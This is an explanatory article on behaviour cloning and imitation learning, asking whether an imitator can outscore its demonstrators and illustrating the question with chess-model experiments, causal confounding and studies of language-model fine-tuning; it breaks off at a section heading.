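# Does behaviour cloning limit what a model can do beyond its demonstrations?

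## What behaviour cloning is, and three ways it could be limited

Behaviour cloning trains a model to act by copying recorded behaviour. A person or a program performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action that followed, and the model learns to predict the action from the situation. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from examples of behaviour instead of from a measure of success. Roboticists use it to teach arms to grasp and cars to steer, and developers of language models use it under other names. People have long worried that a model that only copies may never outperform its demonstrator, may do worse once it acts alone, and may fail when the task changes.

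Behaviour cloning goes back to a self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a van after training on 1,200 simulated road images. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described a network that learned to drive in about five minutes by imitating a human driver.

### Demonstrations, policies and the loss

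A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person or model, called the demonstrator, took in them. Examples include a game of chess and a written solution to an algebra problem, where each situation is the text so far and each action is the next piece of text. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the method doesn't require expertise. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress that the expert in their theorems can be any policy, good or bad.

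A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Shown the opening position, a chess policy might give 0.6 to advancing the king's pawn and 0.4 to advancing the queen's pawn. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. It does so by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

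Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took in it, $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that action, and $N$ is the number of recorded actions. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated action adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy assigned it probability 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, engineers often penalise the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions instead.

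The formula doesn't include the result of the game, so a blunder in the record is a target for the model just as a winning move is. The loss is lowest when the model matches how often the demonstrators played each move, mistakes included, rather than always picking their most common move. Suppose that in some position 60% of them played one move and 40% played another. A policy that gives those moves probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.673, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.984.

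### Language models as cloned policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Foster and colleagues spell out how this fits the scheme above. The situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is simply the old text with that token added. A language model is therefore a policy over next tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss on the answer is a sum over tokens:

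$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If a reference answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first probability 0.8 and the second 0.5, the answer as a whole has probability 0.4 and its loss is 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916.

This is the behaviour-cloning loss, apart from whether the average is taken over answers or single tokens. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, applies it to huge collections of text, so the demonstrators are everyone who wrote that text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies it to the pretrained model, using prompts paired with reference answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT to behavioural cloning in robotics, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces many difficulties of next-token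 training to classic difficulties of cloning. The formula shows one of these difficulties, which is that the model learns to predict each token after a prefix the demonstrator wrote, but in use it must predict each token after a prefix it wrote itself.

Because the form is the same, a theorem about cloning can apply to both a driving network and a language model if its assumptions hold for each.

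### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without an answer to copy. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is a rollout. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the goal is a high average reward $J$ over the model's own answers, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$:

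$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

SFT and the policy gradient both use the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the direction that makes $y$ more probable. SFT applies it to reference answers, all with equal weight, while the policy gradient applies it to answers the model has just produced, each weighted by its reward. Data generated by the model being trained is called on-policy, so human demonstrations and another model's solutions are not on-policy.

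For many tasks, a program can supply the reward. It runs unit tests on code, compares a final number with the known answer or checks a formal proof, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls RL on such rewards the standard way to train language models after pretraining. Many implementations first subtract the average reward of a group of attempts at the same prompt. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, which makes training reduce the probability of the wrong ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a rollout can differ from the demonstration token by token and still reach the correct answer. The checker gives such a rollout full reward, but the SFT loss cannot credit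 it for being correct.

### KL divergence and sampling temperature

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are equal. Take the demonstrators who split 60/40 as $P$ and the policy that splits 90/10 as $Q$. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.311. That is exactly the gap between the two losses computed earlier, 0.984 and 0.673. The cloning loss always divides this way, into a part that comes from the demonstrators' own variety, which no amount of training can remove, and the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model. To clone is to shrink the second part. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives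 0.226. RL uses the measure as a leash: a common objective, set out in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), is the expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference policy, for instance the model as SFT left it.

Sampling temperature is a setting applied when the model acts, after training. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each action's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ a 60/40 split stays as it is. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, which gives 69/31. At 0.1 the split is about 98/2, and as the temperature approaches zero the model always takes its most probable action. A temperature of 2 flattens the split to 55/45. One trained network therefore yields a range of policies, and at low temperature it no longer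 imitates its demonstrators exactly, however well it learned their frequencies. Any claim about how well an imitator can score is therefore incomplete without the temperature.

### Three limits, in one chess program

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess programs only on public games from the website Lichess, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. A rating is an estimate of a player's strength based on wins and losses.

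The score limit is the claim that an imitator's average score never exceeds that of its best demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues give the intuition before they test it. The model's only objective is to match what people do, so one might expect it to equal a human expert at best. If the best demonstrator is rated 1500, a program would have to play above 1500 to disprove the claim. Reaching 1400 would not be enough, even though the program would then beat many of the players it learned from.

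The reliability limit is the claim that an imitator falls below its demonstrator because its errors carry it into unfamiliar situations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, attributes the problem to a mismatch between training, which reduces error in the situations the expert visited, and use, where the learner faces the situations its own actions produce. Pomerleau ran into this with the van. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to get back there. He created the missing examples by shifting every camera image sideways in 14 different ways and correcting the steering direction to match. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that, for robots, a low loss on recorded data cannot rule the problem out. Researchers therefore measure reliability by letting the policy act and comparing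 its total reward with the demonstrator's.

The transfer limit is the claim that an imitator fails on rules, tasks or subjects that its demonstrations do not cover. In chess, one test is whether a model trained on standard games can play variants with different rules. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. For a language model, an equivalent test might be to fine-tune it on algebra and then ask it about law.

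The reliability and transfer limits are easy to confuse because both concern unfamiliar situations. After the program makes a mistake, it is still playing the game the demonstrators knew. A 1500-rated player who took over its bad position would keep playing at that level, so demonstrations from such positions would help, as Pomerleau's shifted images did. After the rules change, the demonstrators' habits may be wrong, and even a million more games of ordinary chess would contain no example of how to beat an army without a king.

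### Why one answer does not settle the others

A rating above 1500 would refute the score limit for that program. It would be much weaker evidence of reliability, because a rating sums up whole games. The program's slips may still have done a lot of damage, even if its advantages over its demonstrators outweighed them. Conversely, a guarantee that an imitator performs only slightly worse than its demonstrator is compatible with a program whose rating stays at exactly 1500.

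The theorems on outscoring demonstrators also tend to rely on assumptions that exclude the question of transfer. Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible input has some chance of appearing in the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways for a model to surpass its sources. In two of them, the test inputs lie within what the sources covered. In the third, no source covered the test inputs, and the model has to combine facts from different sources. Proofs that assume covered inputs don't apply to this third case.

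Measured performance can also differ between the demonstrated task and a variant of it. One chess model in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), playing against other programs, reached a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess, the game in its demonstrations, but only 1539 in Chess960, so its strength partly carried over.

A cloned policy can transfer well to one kind of unfamiliar situation and badly to another, and it can keep following the rules even where it rarely chooses good moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cloned the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after removing from the training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the model still made a legal move 90.2% of the time, against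 100% on ordinary positions. But its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time, against 94.2% on ordinary positions. These boards allow an unusual number of legal moves, which makes the second test harsher. On puzzles from real games that also contained combinations of pieces absent from training, the model chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, against 70.5% on familiar puzzles.

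## The argument that a perfect imitator cannot beat its demonstrators

Suppose a behaviour-cloning model has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Minimising the cloning loss then makes it an exact average of its demonstrators. If it faces the same situations they did and samples its actions from that average without adjustment, its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's score. The mathematics is correct, but real systems rarely meet all of these conditions, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

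### Why the ideal imitator is an average

Let $p(a \mid s)$ be how often the demonstrators take action $a$ in situation $s$. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ gives the general form of the split described earlier, between the demonstrators' own variety and the KL divergence:

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log p(a \mid s) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

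The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices. With enough data and capacity, training reduces the second term to zero, so the model's probabilities equal the demonstrators'. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) applies this decomposition to robot policies and concludes that the ideal clone simply reproduces the action frequencies in the demonstrations.

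Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about scores. They imagine $k$ demonstrators, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and a random one of them answers each input. The answers to an input $x$ then follow the average distribution $\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i(y \mid x)$. Each output has a reward, $r_x(f)$ is the expected reward of policy $f$ on input $x$, and $R(f)$ is its average over a collection of test inputs, the same for everyone. Their Proposition 1 states that, whatever the demonstrators and the test inputs, at least one demonstrator scores as high as the trained model $\hat f$. The proof takes one line:

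$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[r_x(\bar f)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_x(f_i)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The first step holds because the trained model's probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. The second holds because expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, and so is linear in them, which means that averaging the probabilities averages the expected rewards. The proof shows that the model's score equals the demonstrators' mean, which is slightly stronger than the proposition. The model therefore scores below the best demonstrator unless they all score the same.

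Three chess players face the same position, which has seven legal moves. Each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. An exact imitator plays the average of their distributions, so it also finds the best move 40% of the time. If the players' success rates were 60%, 40% and 20%, the imitator's would still be 40%, well below the strongest player's. Training it on more games by the same players would not raise that rate.

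The result depends on sampling without adjustment. Zhang and colleagues' chess programs exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, as the proposition predicts.

### Whole games instead of single moves

Proposition 1 covers one input and one output, but a game or a written answer is a sequence. Yu extends the result by induction over time. At the start, the model and the demonstrator face the same distribution of situations. In any situation, they take each action with the same probability, and the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever took it, so they also face the same distribution at the second step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Complete games therefore have the same distribution, and so does anything measured about them, including wins, length and safety violations.

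Yu mainly discusses robot models that first predict a future, such as the next stretch of video, and then infer the action that goes with it. An ideal model of this kind, sampling from its predicted futures, has the same action probabilities as a direct clone of the same demonstrations. Predicting the future first may make learning easier, but it does not raise the limit on what the model can do.

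With several demonstrators, the extension also requires the model to see its own earlier actions. Suppose a safe has two dials. Alice always sets the first correctly and the second wrongly, and Bob does the reverse, so neither ever opens it. A clone that sees how it set the first dial will continue as the same person would have, so it never opens the safe either. A clone that sees only the current dial sets each one correctly half the time, independently of the other, so it opens the safe on one attempt in four and outperforms both demonstrators. A language model conditions on everything it has written so far, so it resembles the first clone.

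### Imperfect copies

No real model has unlimited data, but theorists have bounded how far a clone trained on limited data scores below its demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) cites a bound for the training task that is proportional to $R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $R$ is the scale of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a related result for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given situation. Such a demonstrator outscores the clone by at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of their complete trajectories. Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

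These results limit how much worse a clone can be than its demonstrator, but they do not prevent an inexact copy from being slightly better. In the three-player example, the lowest possible loss is the players' entropy, 1.748. A model that gives the best move probability 0.46 and each other move 0.09 has a loss of 1.755. A second model that gives the best move 0.34 and each other move 0.11 has a loss of 1.756. The losses are almost identical, but the first model is better than every player and the second is worse than all of them.

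The room for such deviations grows with the length of the task. Yu considers two policies for which the probability of any set of actions differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every situation either might reach. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores over $T$ steps can then differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$. If one policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator, this also limits how far the other's average score can be from the demonstrator's. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 40 moves, the bound is 0.33, so the theorem about perfect copies only loosely constrains copies that are merely good. Still, to benefit from this room, an imitator needs something that makes its errors favour good actions, and the cloning loss does not do that.

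### Demonstrators with different strengths

Zhang and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given input. If some demonstrators contribute more data than others, but in the same proportions on every input, the argument still holds, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The assumption matters when demonstrators contribute most on the inputs they handle best.

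Suppose one chess player specialises in openings and another in endgames. Each finds the best move 90% of the time in their own phase and 30% in the other, so each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions. If both supply the same amount of data on each phase, their exact imitator also scores 60%. But if each specialist supplies 80% of the data in their own phase, the exact imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, which beats both players even at ordinary sampling temperature.

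Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal sampling might allow this and leave the analysis to later work. Abreu and colleagues call the effect skill selection, and conclude that a model can accumulate knowledge from specialists as long as they tend to produce data in their own areas of expertise. Much written text probably meets that condition at least partly, since doctors write more about medicine than plumbers do. A limit still applies to each input separately, so the imitator cannot do better on an opening than the opening specialist's 90%.

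### Information the model does not have

A demonstrator may act on information that the recording leaves out. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe drones filming cars on a highway. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler version. The front car brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it is not braking, which earns full reward. A clone that cannot see the light learns only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns half the driver's reward. More footage would not help, because the clone's loss is already as low as its inputs permit.

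Cloning matches the demonstrator's score if the model sees everything that influenced the demonstrator's choice. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that a weaker condition is enough, and that it is also necessary when we know only which variables affect which. The condition uses a diagram with an arrow from every cause to its effects, except that the arrows leaving the action are removed. Some set of the variables the model sees before acting must block every remaining path between the action and the reward. The tail light violates this condition because it affects both what the driver does and which action is right. If it affected only the driver's action, the model could match the driver's score without seeing it.

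*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to several actions in a row. In one of its examples, a learner that cannot hear car horns can still mimic the driver's decisions perfectly from what it sees. Extra inputs can also make imitation less accurate. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 10,000 random environments for each of several causal diagrams. In one diagram, the score of a clone that used every available variable differed from the demonstrator's by 0.13% on average, compared with 0.04% for a clone whose inputs they chose with the causal criterion.

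Missing information can also help the imitator. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a casino where gamblers unknowingly choose between two machines according to whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino sets the machines to pay less for whichever choice a gambler is inclined to make, so customers win 15% of the time, while choosing at random wins 30%. Suppose a model is trained to clone the customers from data that doesn't record the blinking or the drunkenness. Customers use each machine half the time in this data, so the clone chooses at random and wins twice as often as they do. Proposition 1 does not apply here, because the customers' winnings depend on how their choices correlate with facts outside the model's input.

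When a model acts over several steps, hidden information creates a further problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls delusion. In a minimal example from the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), someone tells an expert which box holds a prize, and the expert opens it. In the demonstrations, the opened box always holds the prize. A model without the tip has to guess, but if it then treats its own guess as it would the expert's choice, it becomes confident that the prize is in the box it chose. *Shaking the foundations* proposes treating the model's own action as an intervention, which is evidence about what follows but not about where the prize was.

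Other remedies change the training method or the demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, and uses the history of each trajectory to correct for both. This method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* proposes withholding information from the demonstrator. A demonstrator who knows less has to explore, and a clone that copies this exploration generalises better.

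### Many samples, and situations nobody demonstrated

The limit applies to the imitator's average score, so its best single output can exceed it. Suppose the three players face ten positions in a row, each like the one above. The chance that a player finds all ten best moves is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, so a thousand recorded attempts would probably include no perfect one. A million samples from the exact imitator would include about 105 perfect attempts, with no change in its average score. Its best output can therefore be better than anything in its training data.

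Someone with a way to recognise a perfect sequence, such as an automatic checker, could pick it out from the attempts. Yu therefore lists best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the best of $N$ attempts, among the steps that can break the equality between a clone and its demonstrator. The players would also do better with a million attempts and the same checker, but in practice a model's attempts are much cheaper than a person's.

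The theorem also does not limit a model's performance in situations that the demonstrations never reach. The model's behaviour there does not affect the loss, so two models with the same minimal loss could play such positions brilliantly or terribly. Zhang and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the training data covers every input, but they point out that their own experiment departs from this assumption. After about move 15, most games are unique, and even a dataset of roughly a billion games contains only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. From then on, the model must generalise from similar positions, and how well it plays depends on how well it does so.

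## How imitators have outperformed their demonstrators

An imitator can outscore its demonstrators if it always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from the average of their behaviour. When demonstrators make different mistakes, this works like a vote and filters those mistakes out. Chess programs that learned only from players rated up to 1000 have reached about 1500 with this method. It fails where most demonstrators make the same mistake, and programs that imitate strong players have usually been weaker than those players. Imitators can also improve on their demonstrators by combining what different demonstrators know, or by training on demonstrations that someone has improved.

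### Low temperature as a majority vote

The three chess players described earlier each find the best of seven moves 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other six. If a model imitates them exactly, lowering its sampling temperature to 0.5 raises its success rate from 40% to 73%. A temperature of 0.25 raises it to 98%, and always choosing the most probable move raises it to 100%. This works because each wrong move has a probability of only 10%, so the best move is always the most probable.

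Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the demonstrators. The winner is the action with the highest average probability,

$$\hat f_{\max}(x) = \arg\max_y \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

and it does not need an actual majority, since 40% was enough in the example. Their Proposition 2 states that this policy outscores the best demonstrator if and only if there is some temperature at and below which the imitator always does so. The proof uses a limit. As the temperature falls to zero, the imitator's probabilities approach those of $\hat f_{\max}$, so its average reward does too. If the limit is strictly above the best demonstrator's score, the rewards at low enough temperatures are also above it.

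The proposition leaves open when the most probable action is good enough. Proposition 3 gives one case, a single demonstrator who acts at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise acts perfectly. If there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible actions and one of them is best, the best action has probability $(1-\rho) + \rho/|\mathcal{Y}|$ and each other action has probability $\rho/|\mathcal{Y}|$. The best action is therefore the most probable for any $\rho < 1$. Each of the three players above fits this description with $\rho = 0.7$, so the example would work just as well with one player, who over many occasions would choose the best action more often than any other.

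The result assumes unlimited data. If a player moved at random 99% of the time and otherwise chose the best of seven moves, that move would have a probability of 15.1%, against 14.1% for each of the others. Identifying the best move reliably would take more than ten thousand recorded choices from that position.

Proposition 4 covers demonstrators who are each perfect in their own area and random elsewhere. Suppose there are three such players and seven legal moves, so that in any position one player knows the best move and the other two guess at random. The best move's average probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/7), or 43%, and each other move's is 9.5%, so the vote is always right. On a test with equal numbers of positions from each area, each player scores only 43%. The vote can beat every player only if the test includes at least two areas, because a specialist tested only on their own area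 scores 100%. Unlike the opening and endgame specialists discussed earlier, these players don't need to supply more data in the areas they know best.

### When demonstrators share a mistake

Suppose a position offers one good move, which scores 1, and one blunder, which scores 0. Two players each choose the blunder with probability 0.7, and a third chooses it with probability 0.2. The blunder's average probability is 0.53, so the vote picks it every time and scores 0, while the third player scores 0.8 on average. An exact imitator sampling at temperature 1 would average 0.47, so lowering the temperature makes the imitator worse in this position.

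The imitator can still win overall if there are a few such positions, because Proposition 2 concerns the average score. Suppose a test mixes this position, where the players share a mistake, with the earlier one, where their errors were scattered. The third player scores 0.8 on the shared mistake and 0.4 on the scattered errors, while the vote scores 0 and 1 respectively. The vote has the higher average as long as shared mistakes account for less than about 43% of the positions.

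Shared mistakes are common in practice. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), on learning from demonstrators of mixed ability, calls it restrictive to assume uniform noise, because a real demonstrator may consistently struggle with one skill without acting randomly overall. Chess players' errors are also partly predictable. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks that imitate Lichess players rated 1100 to 1900 in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. In one position, the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they are rated about 1500.

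In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a later network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the network's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher settings. If Maia-2 predicts weak players accurately, a vote among them would choose the blunder in all of these positions. Because the researchers selected the positions for this property, the collection shows that weak players share many mistakes, but not how often those mistakes occur in ordinary play.

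Even at its weakest setting, Maia-2 seems to contain more chess knowledge than its moves show. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts in the network's internal activity, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy on average, and this accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, which raised accuracy at settings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8% on held-out positions from their collection. Lowering the temperature could not have had this effect, because it never changes which move ranks first. Maia-2 learned from players of many levels, so some of this knowledge may come from the stronger ones.

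### Chess programs that learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues say they got the idea for the main experiment on outscoring demonstrators from a result of the Maia project. Maia's weakest network learned from chess players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at about 1500. Anderson and colleagues had compared playing this network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

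To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained several 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They set a separate cap on player ratings for each model. The models, called ChessFormer, received games as strings of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Nothing restricted them to legal moves, but a model that failed to produce one in five attempts lost the game.

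Each program played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated on Lichess at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. They tested temperatures from 0.001, where play is almost deterministic, to 1.5. At 0.001, the programs with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, well above every player in their training data, but they exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The program with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

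The researchers then examined 100 games that the program with the lowest cap played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position, they compared its move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised the average chance from 37.80% to 39.95%. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a few positions, some above 5 percentage points. This fits the voting explanation, since a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that most similar players would have avoided.

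The program was still far from expert. It chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show that a model can remove errors, and are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

They suggest that the third program failed because its data was less diverse. To measure diversity, they sampled a million games from each dataset and found the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. For each position, they divided the entropy of the players' choices by its maximum, so that 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means every legal move was equally common. Average diversity was highest with a cap of 1000 and lowest with a cap of 1500. They hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips,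 but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such slips.

This evidence is suggestive, but it compares only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions. Entropy also does not distinguish useful variety from harmful variety, because it rises both when players choose between two equally good openings and when they make different blunders. In a more direct test by the same researchers, five simulated experts labelled data using noisy versions of a correct rule. A model trained on their mixed labels beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

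Matches by Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, suggest that small networks playing without a board can do better than the rating of about 1500 that all three chess programs reached. His chess transformer beat the ChessFormer with a cap of 1500 by a margin equivalent to 363 rating points. It beat another network of the same size, which also reads games as characters, by only 166 points. The two opponents' training may have differed in several ways, but size and format alone cannot explain ChessFormer's level.

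Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the answers of several language models on a reading-comprehension test. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so the result doesn't show that the models outperformed their demonstrators.

### Imitating strong players

The advantage shrinks as the demonstrators get better. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the Maia networks' Lichess ratings in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The weakest networks appeared to outperform the players they imitate, but from each training group to the next, the networks' ratings rose much less than the players' did. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, was rated hundreds of points below them, except in very fast games. This conflicts with the Maia team's earlier statement that every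 version plays above its training range. Programs that imitate Go players have similarly stayed at a middling expert level despite learning from top experts and masters.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested the problem near grandmaster level. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games, with the players' ratings as an input. Against people rated about 2500, Allie's performance rating was 2136 when it sampled moves at temperature 1 and 2260 when it always chose its most probable move. Choosing the most probable move, which works like a vote among the human players, therefore still helped, but this version lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. When Allie searched through possible continuations before moving, its performance rating against 2500-rated players rose to 2528. The search used only predictions Allie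 had learned from human games.

Training on games by stronger players does not necessarily make a model stronger either. Badanin trained his chess model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800, and it reached 1837 on a Stockfish-based scale that is not comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on 26 million games with players rated 2200 or higher raised it to 1890. He then fine-tuned 14 copies, each on the games of one current or historical top player. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but none became meaningfully stronger, and the one trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games fell to 1850.

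A likely reason is that strong players calculate many moves ahead, while these networks choose a move without searching. The resulting errors come from the network rather than its demonstrators, so a vote among the demonstrators cannot remove them. Jacob and colleagues found evidence for this when they added search to the Maia networks. At the best settings, search improved move prediction by 0.2 percentage points for 1100-rated players and by 1.1 points for 1900-rated players. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that even the strongest chess network that plays without search learned by imitating a program that searches.

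### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues identify three ways to surpass a group of demonstrators. One is voting, which they call skill denoising. The other two are skill selection, which the opening and endgame specialists illustrated, and skill generalisation, or combining facts from different sources.

They tested all three with a network of facts that had the structure of real Wikidata entries but fictional names, so that no model could know the answers in advance. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others. The researchers fine-tuned language models on short paragraphs the experts wrote about their beliefs, then asked the models to complete individual facts.

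In the denoising experiment, every expert had the same chance of knowing each fact, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were split among many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

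For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strongly the experts favoured topics they knew. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that the model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a training example with input $x$ came from expert $a$. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to supply more of the data about it. The opening and endgame specialists from the earlier example satisfy the condition. In each phase their success rates differ by 0.6 and their shares of the data by 0.6, which gives 0.36. In the experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

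Skill generalisation proved much harder. Suppose one expert knows which town a novelist was born in, and another knows which country the town is in. To name the novelist's country of birth, the model has to combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts knew. It recalled single facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only 34% of questions that required facts from different experts. Simple guessing strategies, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%.

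Adding varied phrasings of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact, the town, before answering raised it to more than 60%. This step replaces one question that no expert could answer with two, each of which some expert could answer, so the task becomes skill selection. None of the three modes covers discovering a skill that no demonstrator had any part of, which Abreu and colleagues leave to future work.

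### Making the demonstrations faster

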